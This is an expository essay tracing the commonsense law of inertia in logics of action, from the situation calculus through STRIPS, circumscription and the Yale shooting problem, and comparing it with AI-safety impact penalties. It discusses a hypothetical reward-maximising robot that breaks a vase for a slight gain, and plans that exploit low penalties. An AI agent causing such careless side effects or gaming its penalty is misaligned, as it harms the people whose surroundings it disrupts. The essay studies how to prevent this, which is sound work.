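# The law of inertia in logics of action and penalties on AI side effects

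## Two assumptions about what stays the same

Logics of action are formal languages in which a computer program can work out the effects of its actions. Since the 1960s their designers have relied on the commonsense law of inertia, the assumption that a fact about the world stays the same unless there is reason to think something has changed it. Since the 2010s researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial agents from doing harm, have proposed a similar-sounding idea called an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's score for changing things that its task does not mention. Both ideas can be summed up as "nothing else changes", but this is a description of the world in the logics and a wish about how the agent should behave in the penalties.

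One example illustrates both assumptions. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, they expect it will probably knock the vase over.

### Facts that can change

The vocabulary of these logics goes back to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so a program works with particular facts about it. A fluent is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, often true or false. "It is raining at place x" and "the vase is intact" are both fluents, each true in some situations and false in others. An action leads from one situation to the next, and result(p,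 σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s.

Planning programs use a smaller notion of state. They fix a list of fluents in advance and represent a state by the set of fluents that are true, and any listed fluent missing from the set counts as false. A state of the room might be {box at left, vase intact, lamp on}.

Suppose the program knows only that moving the box to the right puts the box at the right. It cannot deduce from this that the vase is intact afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple example of the same gap, with one rule for an object's colour after painting and another for its position after moving. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, a program can deduce from these rules that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither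 rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A designer can add a sentence, called a frame axiom, for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. The law of inertia is meant to replace all of these axioms.

It can do so only as a default, a conclusion that a reasoner draws in the absence of contrary evidence and withdraws if such evidence arrives. The stock example, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, is a bird named Tweety. Since birds usually fly, the reasoner concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary deductive logic doesn't allow this, because a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one.

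### Rewards and policies

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which behaviour earns it the most reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. "Markov" means that the present state and action alone fix the probabilities of what comes next, so the present state must include anything from the past that still matters. Formally, the process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r(s, a), a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

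The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is only the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the charge is low, drive back and recharge. It earns 1 point for each can. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and it loses 3 points. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. One policy is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. Solving the process means finding the policy with the greatest expected total reward.

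The room with the vase fits the same pattern. Suppose the robot earns 1 point when the box arrives, each step of delay multiplies that point by 0.9, the straight route takes four steps and the way around the vase takes six. The straight route is then worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and the detour 0.9⁶, about 0.53, so the best policy goes through the vase. This happens even though the designer followed the textbook's advice to reward what one wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to all the others, and Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

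The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that the agent causes but that is not part of its stated goal. Side effects need not be harmful. Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room tends to reflect what people want from it, but add that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Some side effects are also unavoidable. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and McIlraith count a true fluent that a plan makes false as a side effect, so "box at left" becoming false is a side effect of every plan that gets the box to the right. They call such side effects necessary, and call those that only some plans produce, such as the broken vase, discretionary.

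Researchers also need a do-nothing action, or "noop", to ask what would have happened without the agent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every agent has one, and that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. Doing nothing can cause harm, however. The can-collecting robot can wait at no risk, but a robot holding a heavy box over a vase may drop the box if it suddenly stops doing anything. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) mentions a self-driving car in the middle of a bend, which would crash if it did nothing.

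### One sentence, two readings

"Nothing else changes" can be a prediction. Klassen and McIlraith spell it out for STRIPS, a widely used format for planning problems, in which each action carries a list of fluents that it makes true (Add) and a list of those that it makes false (Del). The state after action a in state s is

$$\delta(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a).$$

Moving the box has "box at left" on its Del list and "box at right" on its Add list. Removing the first from {box at left, vase intact, lamp on} and adding the second gives {box at right, vase intact, lamp on}. The formula carries over every fact that is on neither list, so nobody has to write anything about the vase or the lamp. The robot can infer that the vase is still intact.

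This inference is reliable only if the lists are correct. If the route runs through the vase and nobody put "vase intact" on the Del list, the robot will wrongly conclude from the formula that the vase is still intact.

The same words can also express a preference. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". In the example with the two routes, the scores differ by about 0.125 points, so any larger penalty for breaking the vase is enough to make the robot take the longer route.

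The law of inertia settles facts that a logical description leaves open, such as whether a vase is intact or in pieces. A side-effect penalty gives weight to changes that the reward function leaves out and therefore counts as zero. A robot that predicted an intact vase and finds shards has to withdraw the prediction, but the shards don't refute a preference for whole vases. A strong enough reason to break the vase can outweigh that preference. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The penalty should be large enough to protect a vase in the robot's way and small enough to let the robot cook.

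A robot that predicts perfectly but has no preference for leaving things as they are will foresee breaking the vase and drive on anyway. If it has the preference but can't predict, it can't tell which route spares the vase. Naiff and Goel therefore count a model that predicts the effects of actions among the three things a low-impact agent needs. In a Markov decision process, that model is the transition function p. It already gives the probability of every next state, including whether the vase stays intact, so a designer who has p in full needs no separate law of inertia.

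A default about facts does not always aim at the most likely answer. Antoniou, writing on default logic, gives the example of the presumption of innocence. Without evidence to the contrary, a court assumes that the accused is innocent, and it would do so even if most defendants were guilty, because convicting an innocent person is so much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The default is stated as a belief but justified as a policy. The two readings of "nothing else changes" therefore differ more in their justification than in their wording. The usual defence of the prediction is that most things do not change when somebody acts. The defence of the preference is that people have mostly arranged things as they want them, and that a careless change is more likely to hurt than to help.

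### Four questions for any such default

The sentence is incomplete however one reads it. To build it into a machine, one has to settle what to compare the new state with, which facts to compare, how to count the differences, and who caused them.

The natural comparison for the prediction is with the moment just before the action, so each fluent keeps the value it had then. The preference could use any of several comparisons. Suppose a colleague carries the vase to the kitchen while the robot is working. The room has changed since the robot started, but it is the same as it would be now if the robot had stood still. Researchers call the state used for comparison the baseline, and according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects often takes it from a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

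Whether most things stay the same depends on what counts as a thing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with an invented property: a particle is a fridgeon at any moment when Fodor's fridge is switched on. Flipping the switch therefore changes every particle in the universe. No logician would include fridgeons among the fluents, but it is hard to say what principle excludes them. Because a logic can easily describe the switch's effect on fridgeons, *The Frame Problem* presents this as an objection to the grounds for the law of inertia. Penalties face the same difficulty with ordinary objects. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state.

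*How are the differences counted?* A designer of penalties has to decide whether a hundred broken vases are worse than one, and how a broken vase compares with a rug that has slipped an inch. Klassen and McIlraith's simplest proposal counts the fluents that differ and weights them equally, though they allow that a designer may want to give the vase more weight. Prediction also requires a way to compare sets of changes, though less obviously, if the reasoner assumes that as little as possible has changed. Suppose the robot returns to find a puddle next to an overturned vase. The vase may have fallen and spilled its water, or someone may have emptied it elsewhere, knocked it over, and then spilled a glass of water in the same spot. A reasoner who assumes minimal change will prefer the first explanation.

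The prediction that things stay the same has to allow for changes that an action causes but nobody has listed. In an example from *The Frame Problem*, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, and the spoon resting in the cup comes along. The preference that things stay the same raises a question of responsibility. If a draught tips over a vase, it seems wrong to penalise the robot, but less wrong if the robot left open the window that let in the draught. Classical planning avoids the question of outside causes by assuming that only the planner's own actions change anything. In practice, colleagues, weather and machinery change the room at the same time.

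Published work on penalties usually divides them into fewer parts. Krakovna and colleagues split a penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure, the function that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The deviation measure determines both which facts to count and how to count them, and the choice of baseline usually determines whom the penalty treats as the cause of a change. Keeping the four questions separate helps in comparing penalties with the logics, since the two traditions could well agree on one and differ on another.

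### What "precursor" could mean

AI safety researchers have themselves suggested a connection between the old assumption and the new one. Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that side effects seem, "intuitively", related to the frame problem, the difficulty of saying what actions leave unchanged without writing out every frame axiom. Krakovna and colleagues write in their introduction that the two problems are related. Neither group explains the connection in these passages.

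Calling the law of inertia a precursor of impact penalties can mean that it influenced them, in that the people who designed the penalties took a definition, a technique or a warning about what fails from the logics of action. Such a claim has to be checked against documents, by looking at citations and at how the citing papers use the cited work. A passing reference shows little more than that the writer knew of the work.

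It can also be a claim that the logicians had already solved the problem, or a good part of it, whether or not anyone in AI safety noticed or cited their work. To support that claim, one has to show that the two groups faced the same problem and that the logicians' solution still works when restated in the terms of AI safety. It might not, since a rule that correctly predicts what happens to vases could be useless for protecting them.

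The weakest claim is that the two look alike when compared today. Klassen and McIlraith, for example, note that solutions to the frame problem minimised change, and that avoiding side effects sometimes involves minimisation too. The likeness can be useful because it suggests where to look for failures that have occurred in one field but not the other. On its own, however, it is not evidence that the earlier work influenced the later work or solved its problem in advance.

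## 1963 to 1985: how the law of inertia was stated

John McCarthy sketched a first formalism for reasoning about actions in 1963. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes replaced it with a fuller one, the situation calculus. Its central device is the function result, introduced above. Since its value is itself a situation, the function can take that value as an input again. If p looks up a number in situation s₀ and then dials it, the situation at the end is

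$$result(p,\ dial,\ result(p,\ lookup,\ s_0)).$$

A designer describes an action with an axiom that connects facts in one situation to facts in the next. McCarthy and Hayes give one for opening a safe:

$$has(p,k,s) \land fits(k,sf) \land at(p,sf,s) \rightarrow open(sf,\ result(p,\ opens(sf,k),\ s)).$$

If p has a key that fits the safe and is standing at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p uses the key. The axiom describes only the effect on the safe, so it can't be used to infer whether p still has the key afterwards.

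The formalism also lets a program reason about situations that never occur. For example, Mr Smith can work out enough about selling his car for $250 to decide against it. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this is only an approximation, since a man asked how he would feel after challenging somebody to a duel may reply that he can't imagine the state of mind in which he would do it. An impact penalty that compares the actual world with one in which the agent stayed idle relies on the same kind of hypothetical situation.

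### The telephone example

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that p can get into conversation with q by looking up q's number and dialling it. In s₀, p has a telephone and a phone book that lists q, and q is at home. One axiom is that anyone who has the book and looks up a listed person then has the right idea of that person's number. Another is that if p has a telephone and q is at home when p dials q's number, the two are then in conversation.

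The axiom about looking up, applied to s₀, implies that p has the right number in the next situation, s₁. Applying the axiom about dialling to s₁ also requires that q is at home and that p has a telephone in s₁. The premises state these two facts only for s₀, and no axiom carries them over to s₁. The axioms don't rule out that the telephone vanished while p was looking up the number, so the proof cannot be completed.

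To get past this point, McCarthy and Hayes rewrote the axiom about looking up a number so that q is still wherever q was before p opened the book, and p still has whatever p had. This makes the proof work, but they called the added hypotheses "quite ad hoc". The new axiom preserves only two kinds of fact, and only for one action. It also rules out more than side effects of p's action, because it assumes that q doesn't walk out of the house while p is reading.

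The added hypotheses are frame axioms, and by McCarthy and Hayes's count, n actions and m fluents might require mn of them. For 50 actions and 40 fluents, that makes 2,000, and every further action adds 40. If each action changes three fluents, the designer has 150 effects to describe. In the other 1,850 combinations, the action leaves the fluent unchanged.

### "Presumed unchanged"

McCarthy and Hayes saw two ways out. One is to declare a number of fluents as attached to a "frame". The designer then describes an action by naming the fluents that it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". They took the idea from computer programs. In ALGOL, a programming language of the time, the assignment

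$$location(p) := y$$

gives one variable a new value and leaves every other variable alone, simply because assignments work that way. Since p may be unable to reach y, they replaced y by tryfor(y, x), which equals y if p gets there from x and x if something bars the way. They also noticed a complication. Components of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. A person and a suitcase, for instance, move separately until the person picks the suitcase up. They thought that ALGOL's way of grouping variables into blocks might help with this, but did not pursue it.

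Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson used much the same idea in STRIPS (1971), the planning system they developed at SRI for the robot Shakey. The action of looking up q's number has "p knows the number" on its Add list and nothing on its Del list. The initial description is {p has a book, p has a telephone, q is at home}. After the look-up it contains all three facts and the new one, so p can dial. The two facts that blocked the proof of 1969 survive because the program leaves in place whatever it has no instruction to delete, without any inference about them. For 50 actions the designer writes 50 pairs of lists, with a total of 150 entries if each action changes three fluents.

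The assumption is thus built into the procedure that updates the description, and no axiom states it. Erik Sandewall, who took part in the research of those years, recalls in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2006) that logicians repeatedly used STRIPS as a challenge, since anyone who wanted to reason about actions in logic had to find a way to do within logic what STRIPS did outside it. The lists also have the problem shown by the suitcase example. If a robot moves a table with a telephone on it, the designer must have foreseen the telephone when writing the lists for moving tables.

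### Defaults inside logic

The other solution McCarthy and Hayes proposed came from a different concern, that dialling a number doesn't always lead to a conversation. The page may be missing from the phone book, someone may have inked out the number, the caller may be blind, or the telephone company may have printed the wrong entry. They listed seven such obstacles and remarked that one can think of as many more as one likes. Researchers later called the impossibility of writing down every condition on which an action's success depends the qualification problem.

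They therefore suggested an operator called "normally". A program told that dialling normally leads to a conversation could infer that it probably will, as long as this is consistent with everything else it has been told. If the program learns that the telephone system is out of order, it can no longer draw that inference. They added in a single sentence that many of the problems behind the frame might be solved the same way, but warned that the ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

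"Probably" has no numerical value in this scheme. McCarthy and Hayes objected to attaching probabilities to every statement, partly because people seldom have the information needed to assign them. Researchers later formulated impact penalties in Markov decision processes, which have probabilities built in.

Sandewall turned the suggestion about frames into an explicit rule in 1971. In his notation, IS(o, p, s) means that object o has property p in situation s, and Succ(s, a) is the situation after action a:

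$$IS(o,p,s),\ \text{Unless } ENDS(o,p,Succ(s,a)) \Rightarrow IS(o,p,Succ(s,a)).$$

An "Unless" condition is met when one cannot prove what follows it. The telephone belongs to p in s₀, and one cannot prove that this ends when p looks up a number, so the telephone still belongs to p. Because ENDS is an ordinary predicate, one ending can imply another. Sandewall's examples include the rule that if x supports y and x moves, then y moves too. With this rule, the telephone moves with the table even though the description of the action doesn't mention the telephone, which Sandewall counted as an advantage over STRIPS. Logicians now call a change like the telephone's an indirect effect, or ramification.

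He also noticed that rules of this sort can conflict. If A is true and the rules are "A, unless B, gives C" and "A, unless C, gives B", then applying the first rule first gives C, which blocks B, while applying the second rule first gives B, which blocks C. Both results are valid, and the rules give no basis for choosing between them. Sandewall suggested ranking the rules by priority.

Raymond Reiter gave the default its best-known form. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, already included a "frame default" in his survey of the kinds of default reasoning in artificial intelligence. Two years later he wrote it as

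$$\frac{R(x,s)\ :\ M\,R(x,f(x,s))}{R(x,f(x,s))}.$$

If x has property R in situation s, and assuming that x still has R after action f causes no contradiction, one may conclude that x still has R. The letter M marks the part that only needs to be consistent. Lifschitz illustrates the default in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* with a room that contains Alice. When Bob enters, the default lets one conclude that Alice is still there. Carol was outside at the start, and concluding that she is still outside requires a second default, for facts that are false. The second default doesn't keep Bob outside, because the axiom about entering puts him in the room, which contradicts the assumption that he stayed out.

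According to Sandewall, Reiter described the frame default as a formal version of "the so-called 'STRIPS assumption'". But by 1980 nobody had used it to describe a particular domain and checked what conclusions followed. Lifschitz judges that one could only call it promising at that time.

### From obstacles to changes

McCarthy meanwhile developed circumscription, a method of drawing default conclusions by making the set of exceptions as small as possible. He liked to introduce it with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river with one boat. The puzzle makes sense only if the solver may assume that there is no bridge and that the boat has no hole, although the text mentions neither. In 1977, McCarthy proposed concluding by default that the objects one can show to exist are the only ones of their kind.

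In 1980 McCarthy applied circumscription to actions, using a predicate named *prevents*. If nothing prevents moving x onto y, then x is on y afterwards. Circumscribing *prevents* means assuming that the only obstacles are those the known facts imply. This deals with the qualification problem, because the exceptions are things that stop an action from working. It leaves open what happens to the objects that the action doesn't touch.

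For the frame problem the exceptions have to be changes. The tool is a predicate ab, for "abnormal", which is true of anything that fails to stay as it was. Let T(ab, q) stand for all the axioms together, where q is a predicate whose truth values the reasoner wants to find out. The circumscription of ab is then the formula

$$T(ab,q) \land \neg\exists a\,\exists r\,[\,T(a,r) \land a \subsetneq ab\,].$$

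Circumscription requires that the axioms hold and that no other choice of predicates satisfies them with a strictly smaller set of abnormal things. Lifschitz stresses that "smaller" compares sets by inclusion, not by size. A history in which only block 1 is abnormal is better than one in which blocks 1 and 2 are. But if one history makes block 1 abnormal and another makes blocks 2 and 3 abnormal, neither is better. An impact penalty turns changes into a number, so it always ranks one history above another or gives them the same score.

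### The Stanford file of September 1985

A file from the computer of Stanford's AI laboratory, dated 6 September 1985, preserves an early attempt to apply this method to the frame problem. It contains a conference abstract, sent the day before under the login name VAL, and a short unsigned note. VAL was Vladimir Lifschitz. *Notes on Lifschitz's Circumscriptive Theories* (1988), another file from McCarthy's area of the same computer, begins by discussing "VAL's formalism", and *VAL's papers* (1989) lists "Computing circumscription" (1985), which Lifschitz wrote. The note is very probably McCarthy's, since it was kept in a file bearing his initials, JMC, and only the abstract carries another sender's name.

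*Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (VAL, 1985) proposes to formalise "the Common Sense Law of Inertia", stated as "Generally, things remain as they were". The abstract then restates the law as a minimisation, in which the difference between a fluent's values before and after an event is as small as possible given what is known about the event. For a fluent that is true or false of objects, such as "on the table", the difference is the set of objects for which its value changes.

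The example has six blocks, each either on the table or on the floor. B1, B2 and B3 start on the table, and B4, B5 and B6 on the floor. Somebody puts B4 on the table. Writing ontable for positions before the event and ontable′ for positions after it, Lifschitz adds the axiom

$$\neg ab\,x \supset (ontable\ x \equiv ontable'\,x),$$

by which every block that is not abnormal is on the table afterwards exactly if it was there before. The sign ≡ means that both sides are true or both are false. The axiom therefore preserves false facts as well as true ones, and does the work of Reiter's default and its mirror image.

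The axiom alone settles little. B4 must be abnormal, because its position has changed. Each of the other five blocks could be in either place, which leaves 32 arrangements, and all of them satisfy the axiom as long as the blocks that moved count as abnormal. Circumscription eliminates 31. If B1 has jumped to the floor, the abnormal set contains B1 and B4, and the smaller set with B4 alone would also satisfy the axioms. Only the arrangement in which the other five blocks have stayed put survives this test. (The file prints the result as "ab x ≡ x≠B4", evidently a slip for x = B4.)

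The reasoner must be able to vary ontable′ while it looks for smaller abnormal sets. If ontable′ were fixed, the reasoner could not rule out any of the 32 arrangements and could only identify which blocks had moved in each.

Lifschitz next gives the general law for the situation calculus, with e for an event:

$$\neg ab(x,e,s) \supset (p(x,s) \equiv p(x,result(e,s))).$$

"Unfortunately, this doesn't quite work," he continues, at least where blocks can be stacked. Minimizing abnormality in one situation can conflict with minimizing it in another, and some of the resulting minima don't match the intended picture.

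A small example, not his own, shows how that can happen. Somebody paints block C and then tries to move block A onto block B, which succeeds only if nothing is on B. In the expected history, no block moves during the painting, and then A moves onto B. In another history, block D moves onto B during the painting, so A cannot move. Neither set of position changes contains the other, so circumscription accepts both histories. Counting changes would not separate them either, because each history has exactly one.

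Lifschitz saw two ways out. One is to treat an action as impossible when its preconditions fail, rather than as an action without effect. Since the function result returns a value for every event, some of its values then correspond to no possible situation, so he added a predicate, exists, to mark the values that do correspond to one. He could prove that this version has a single minimum with the properties one would expect. The other way is to give minimising earlier changes priority over minimising later ones, which rules out the hop in the painting case. He had not yet worked on that idea, and he didn't know whether even the simple world of table and floor would cause trouble once he restated it in the situation calculus. In his later history, Lifschitz credits the proof that minimising change can fail to the Yale shooting problem, a simpler example that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott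 presented in 1986. The abstract is evidence that he had met the difficulty at least several months earlier.

### The name, and a ball on a curved track

It is unclear who coined the name "law of inertia". The idea is centuries older than computers, since Leibniz wrote in 1679 that one presumes everything to remain in its present state. In artificial intelligence, McCarthy and Hayes used only the phrase "presumed unchanged", Sandewall used "frame rule", and Reiter used "frame default" and "STRIPS assumption". Lifschitz's abstract contains an early use of "law of inertia", but he neither claims the term nor credits it to anyone. He wrote it with capital letters, which may mean that he expected McCarthy to recognise it. The unsigned note beside the abstract has "common sense inertia" in its title. Lifschitz, McCarthy or somebody else in their circle could have coined the term.

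The note compares this inertia with the physicists' kind. It describes an experiment in which people predict the path of a ball that rolls to the end of a circular track. The ball continues in a straight line, in the direction it had at the end. Commonsense inertia predicts that the ball will keep doing what it was doing, so the prediction depends on how one describes the motion. Someone who describes the ball as moving in a circle will wrongly predict that it keeps curving, while someone who describes it as moving in a certain direction at a certain speed will get the physicist's answer from the same law. "Notice that the common sense inertial prediction is language dependent," the author writes. A third description, which records only the ball's position, would lead to the prediction that it stops at the end of the track.

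Direction and speed are not clearly the right fluents, because the ball's direction changes at every instant on the track while its curve stays constant. A reasoner who chooses direction and speed must therefore treat the whole ride as an exception caused by the track. The note's other example also favours the curve. When a driver turns the steering wheel to a certain position and holds it there, the car continues in a circle.

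In Lifschitz's formula, p can be any fluent, so the formula does not settle which description to use. Someone must decide beforehand what to count as staying the same, and the prediction comes out right because of the knowledge used in that decision. Fodor made a similar point two years later with his fridgeons, and designers of impact penalties ran into the same dependence on description in the 2010s.

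## 1986 to 1996: minimising change gives wrong answers, and the repairs

Lifschitz had briefly described the problem with minimising change, using an example about blocks. The problem became famous through an example from Yale in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) showed that a reasoner who minimises change cannot conclude that the person shot at dies. They had presented the problem in a Yale report in October 1985, a month after Lifschitz's abstract.

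Their complaint was partly about method. Logicians had studied the formal properties of default reasoning, and programmers had used default rules by intuition, but few people had connected the two. The persistence of facts was a good test because everyone agrees on the right answers.

### Load, wait, shoot

Write T(f, s) for "fluent f is true in situation s". Hanks and McDermott use four axioms:

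$$T(alive, S_0)$$

$$T(loaded,\ result(load, s))$$

$$T(loaded, s) \rightarrow ab(alive, shoot, s) \land T(dead,\ result(shoot, s))$$

$$T(f,s) \land \neg ab(f,e,s) \rightarrow T(f,\ result(e,s))$$

The person is alive at the start. Loading always leaves the gun loaded. Shooting with a loaded gun kills the person and is an exception to the rule that living people stay alive. The last axiom is the law of inertia, stated here only for true facts. There is no axiom about waiting.

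S₁ is the situation after loading, S₂ the one after waiting and S₃ the one after shooting. Without circumscription, one can deduce that the person is alive in S₀ and that the gun is loaded in S₁, but nothing about S₂ or S₃. Circumscription is supposed to supply the missing conclusions.

If the gun is loaded in S₂, the axiom about shooting makes ab(alive, shoot, S₂) true. If it is not loaded in S₂, it stopped being loaded during the wait, and the law of inertia makes ab(loaded, wait, S₁) true. Every history that fits the axioms therefore contains at least one of these exceptions, and either one alone is enough to satisfy the axioms.

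| | The gun stays loaded | The gun empties during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only exception | ab(alive, shoot, S₂) | ab(loaded, wait, S₁) |
| S₁ | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S₂ | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S₃ | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |

(The gun is still loaded after the fatal shot because no axiom mentions that firing empties it.)

Circumscription can't choose between the two histories, because each has one exception and the exceptions differ, so neither set of exceptions contains the other. Counting exceptions would also give a tie. Circumscription therefore accepts both histories and supports only the conclusions they share, which are that the person is alive and the gun loaded in S₁ and that the person is alive in S₂. It doesn't determine whether the person is alive or dead in S₃.

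Sometimes a logic should leave a question open. Suppose that Quakers are usually pacifists, that Republicans usually are not, and that Nixon is both. Hanks and McDermott see nothing wrong with a logic that doesn't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist. In the gun example, however, everyone expects the gun to stay loaded. Concluding that it empties itself is an unwanted way of keeping the number of exceptions down, rather like a bizarre plan that earns an agent a low impact penalty.

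Hanks and McDermott explain how the unwanted history arises. A reasoner who works forward from S₀ assumes that nothing odd happens during the loading or the waiting, finds the gun loaded in S₂, and concludes that the shot kills the person. A reasoner who works backward from S₃ starts with the default assumption that the person survives the shot. The gun then can't have been loaded in S₂, although it was in S₁, so the wait must have unloaded it. Circumscription allows both lines of reasoning. Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic produce the same two outcomes, so a change of notation does not help. After reading the Yale report, McCarthy admitted in a January 1986 message, preserved in SAILDART (1986), that circumscription did not always do what was wanted. He did not yet know whether to change circumscription, the theories about abnormality, or both.

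### Earlier changes first

Lifschitz's abstract had already suggested giving priority to minimising earlier changes, and in 1986 he and Yoav Shoham each developed the idea. Shoham defined "chronologically minimal" histories, in which exceptions come as late as possible. Lifschitz devised pointwise circumscription, which minimises the exceptions one at a time, each for a particular fact, event and situation, in an order that the user can specify. In the Yale example, the two histories first differ over whether the gun stays loaded during the wait. It can stay loaded without breaking any axiom, so a reasoner who settles earlier events first concludes that it does, and the death then follows from the shot.

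Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gives the right answer but thought it defeated the purpose. Circumscription had been attractive because one general formula was supposed to pick out the sensible conclusions in every subject. Now someone had to know those conclusions beforehand, find an ordering that yields them, and write it into the formula. They concluded that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion" and that the formula merely records it.

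They also saw that the criterion could be wrong. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded. But the criterion, which minimises earlier changes first, keeps it loaded for as long as nothing contradicts this.

The criterion does worse at explaining what has already happened. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Gustafsson and Doherty, 1996) uses the Stanford murder mystery as an example. A person is alive at time 0 and dead at time 10, and somebody fires a gun between times 2 and 6. If the gun was loaded, the shot killed the person and emptied the gun, but nobody recorded whether it was loaded. The natural inference is that it was. The criterion, however, favours putting off every change for as long as possible. If the gun was loaded, the first change happens by time 6. If it was empty, nothing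 has to change until time 10, when the person dies for no reason. The criterion therefore selects the unexplained death.

Gustafsson and Doherty avoid this with occlusion, a device Sandewall had introduced. The predicate Occlude(t, f) is true when fluent f is allowed to change at time t, and only action descriptions can make it true. For instance, firing a loaded gun allows "alive" and "loaded" to change between times 2 and 6. The reasoner first makes the set of allowed changes as small as the action descriptions permit, and only then adds the observations and the rule that no fluent changes unless it is allowed to. In the murder mystery the person died, so "alive" must have been allowed to change. Only a shot from a loaded gun allows that, so the gun was loaded at time 2. Since "loaded" was not allowed to change before then, the gun was also loaded at time 0. The observed death does not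 affect which changes are allowed, so the reasoner can't allow a later one to explain it.

By the end of the 1980s the Yale problem had set off a "flurry of responses", as Baker and Ginsberg put it in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*. They hold that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. Shooting a living person with a loaded gun then counts as an exception even if the events in the story never lead to that situation. Assuming that the gun unloads itself during the wait therefore adds an exception without removing one, so minimising exceptions no longer favours that assumption.

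### One axiom per fluent

Another line of work stopped minimising change during reasoning. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* traces one of its ideas to Andrew Haas, who in 1987 proposed axioms stating which actions must have occurred for a given change to happen. For example, if a robot is holding an object in one situation and not in the next, the action in between was putting the object down. This single axiom covers painting, waiting, dialling and every other action that leaves the object in the robot's hand.

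In 1991 Reiter turned this into a systematic method. Take the fluent "x is broken", which Brachman and Levesque (2003) also use in their textbook, and suppose that dropping a fragile object breaks it and that repairing an object mends it. Collect everything that can make the fluent true in one condition, γ⁺, and everything that can make it false in another, γ⁻:

$$\gamma^+(x,a):\ a = drop(x) \land fragile(x) \qquad\qquad \gamma^-(x,a):\ a = repair(x)$$

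The effect axioms are then

$$\gamma^+(x,a) \rightarrow broken(x, result(a,s)), \qquad \gamma^-(x,a) \rightarrow \neg broken(x, result(a,s)).$$

They don't determine what happens to a broken vase when somebody turns on the lamp. For that, Reiter assumes that the list of effects is complete. If x was whole and is now broken, γ⁺ must have held, and if x was broken and is now whole, γ⁻ must have held:

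$$\neg broken(x,s) \land broken(x,result(a,s)) \rightarrow \gamma^+(x,a)$$

$$broken(x,s) \land \neg broken(x,result(a,s)) \rightarrow \gamma^-(x,a)$$

Suppose x is broken after action a. Either it was whole before, in which case γ⁺ held, or it was already broken, in which case γ⁻ did not hold, since otherwise x would now be whole. Conversely, if γ⁺ held, x is broken now. If x was already broken and γ⁻ did not hold, x must still be broken, because only γ⁻ could have mended it. The four implications therefore reduce to one equivalence, the successor state axiom:

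$$broken(x,result(a,s)) \equiv \gamma^+(x,a) \lor \big(broken(x,s) \land \neg\gamma^-(x,a)\big).$$

With γ⁺ and γ⁻ written out, x is broken after a if and only if either a was dropping x and x is fragile, or x was already broken and a was not repairing it. Lin (2003) points out in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* that the method also requires that γ⁺ and γ⁻ never hold together. Otherwise one action would have to leave the same object both broken and whole.

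The Yale problem now has a single answer. Loading is the only action in the axioms that affects "loaded", and shooting a loaded gun is the only one that affects "dead", so

$$loaded(result(a,s)) \equiv a = load \lor loaded(s),$$

$$dead(result(a,s)) \equiv (a = shoot \land loaded(s)) \lor dead(s).$$

The gun is loaded in S₁, so it is loaded in S₂, and the person is dead in S₃. This follows by ordinary deduction, with no second history to rule out.

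With 40 fluents and 50 actions, the designer writes 40 successor state axioms and 50 precondition axioms, which state when each action is possible. The total is 90, compared with 2,000 in McCarthy and Hayes's count. The designer also has to state that different names stand for different actions, so that loading is not another name for repairing. Successor state axioms are slightly longer than frame axioms. If each action changes three fluents, the 150 effects are spread over 40 axioms, with about four conditions in each.

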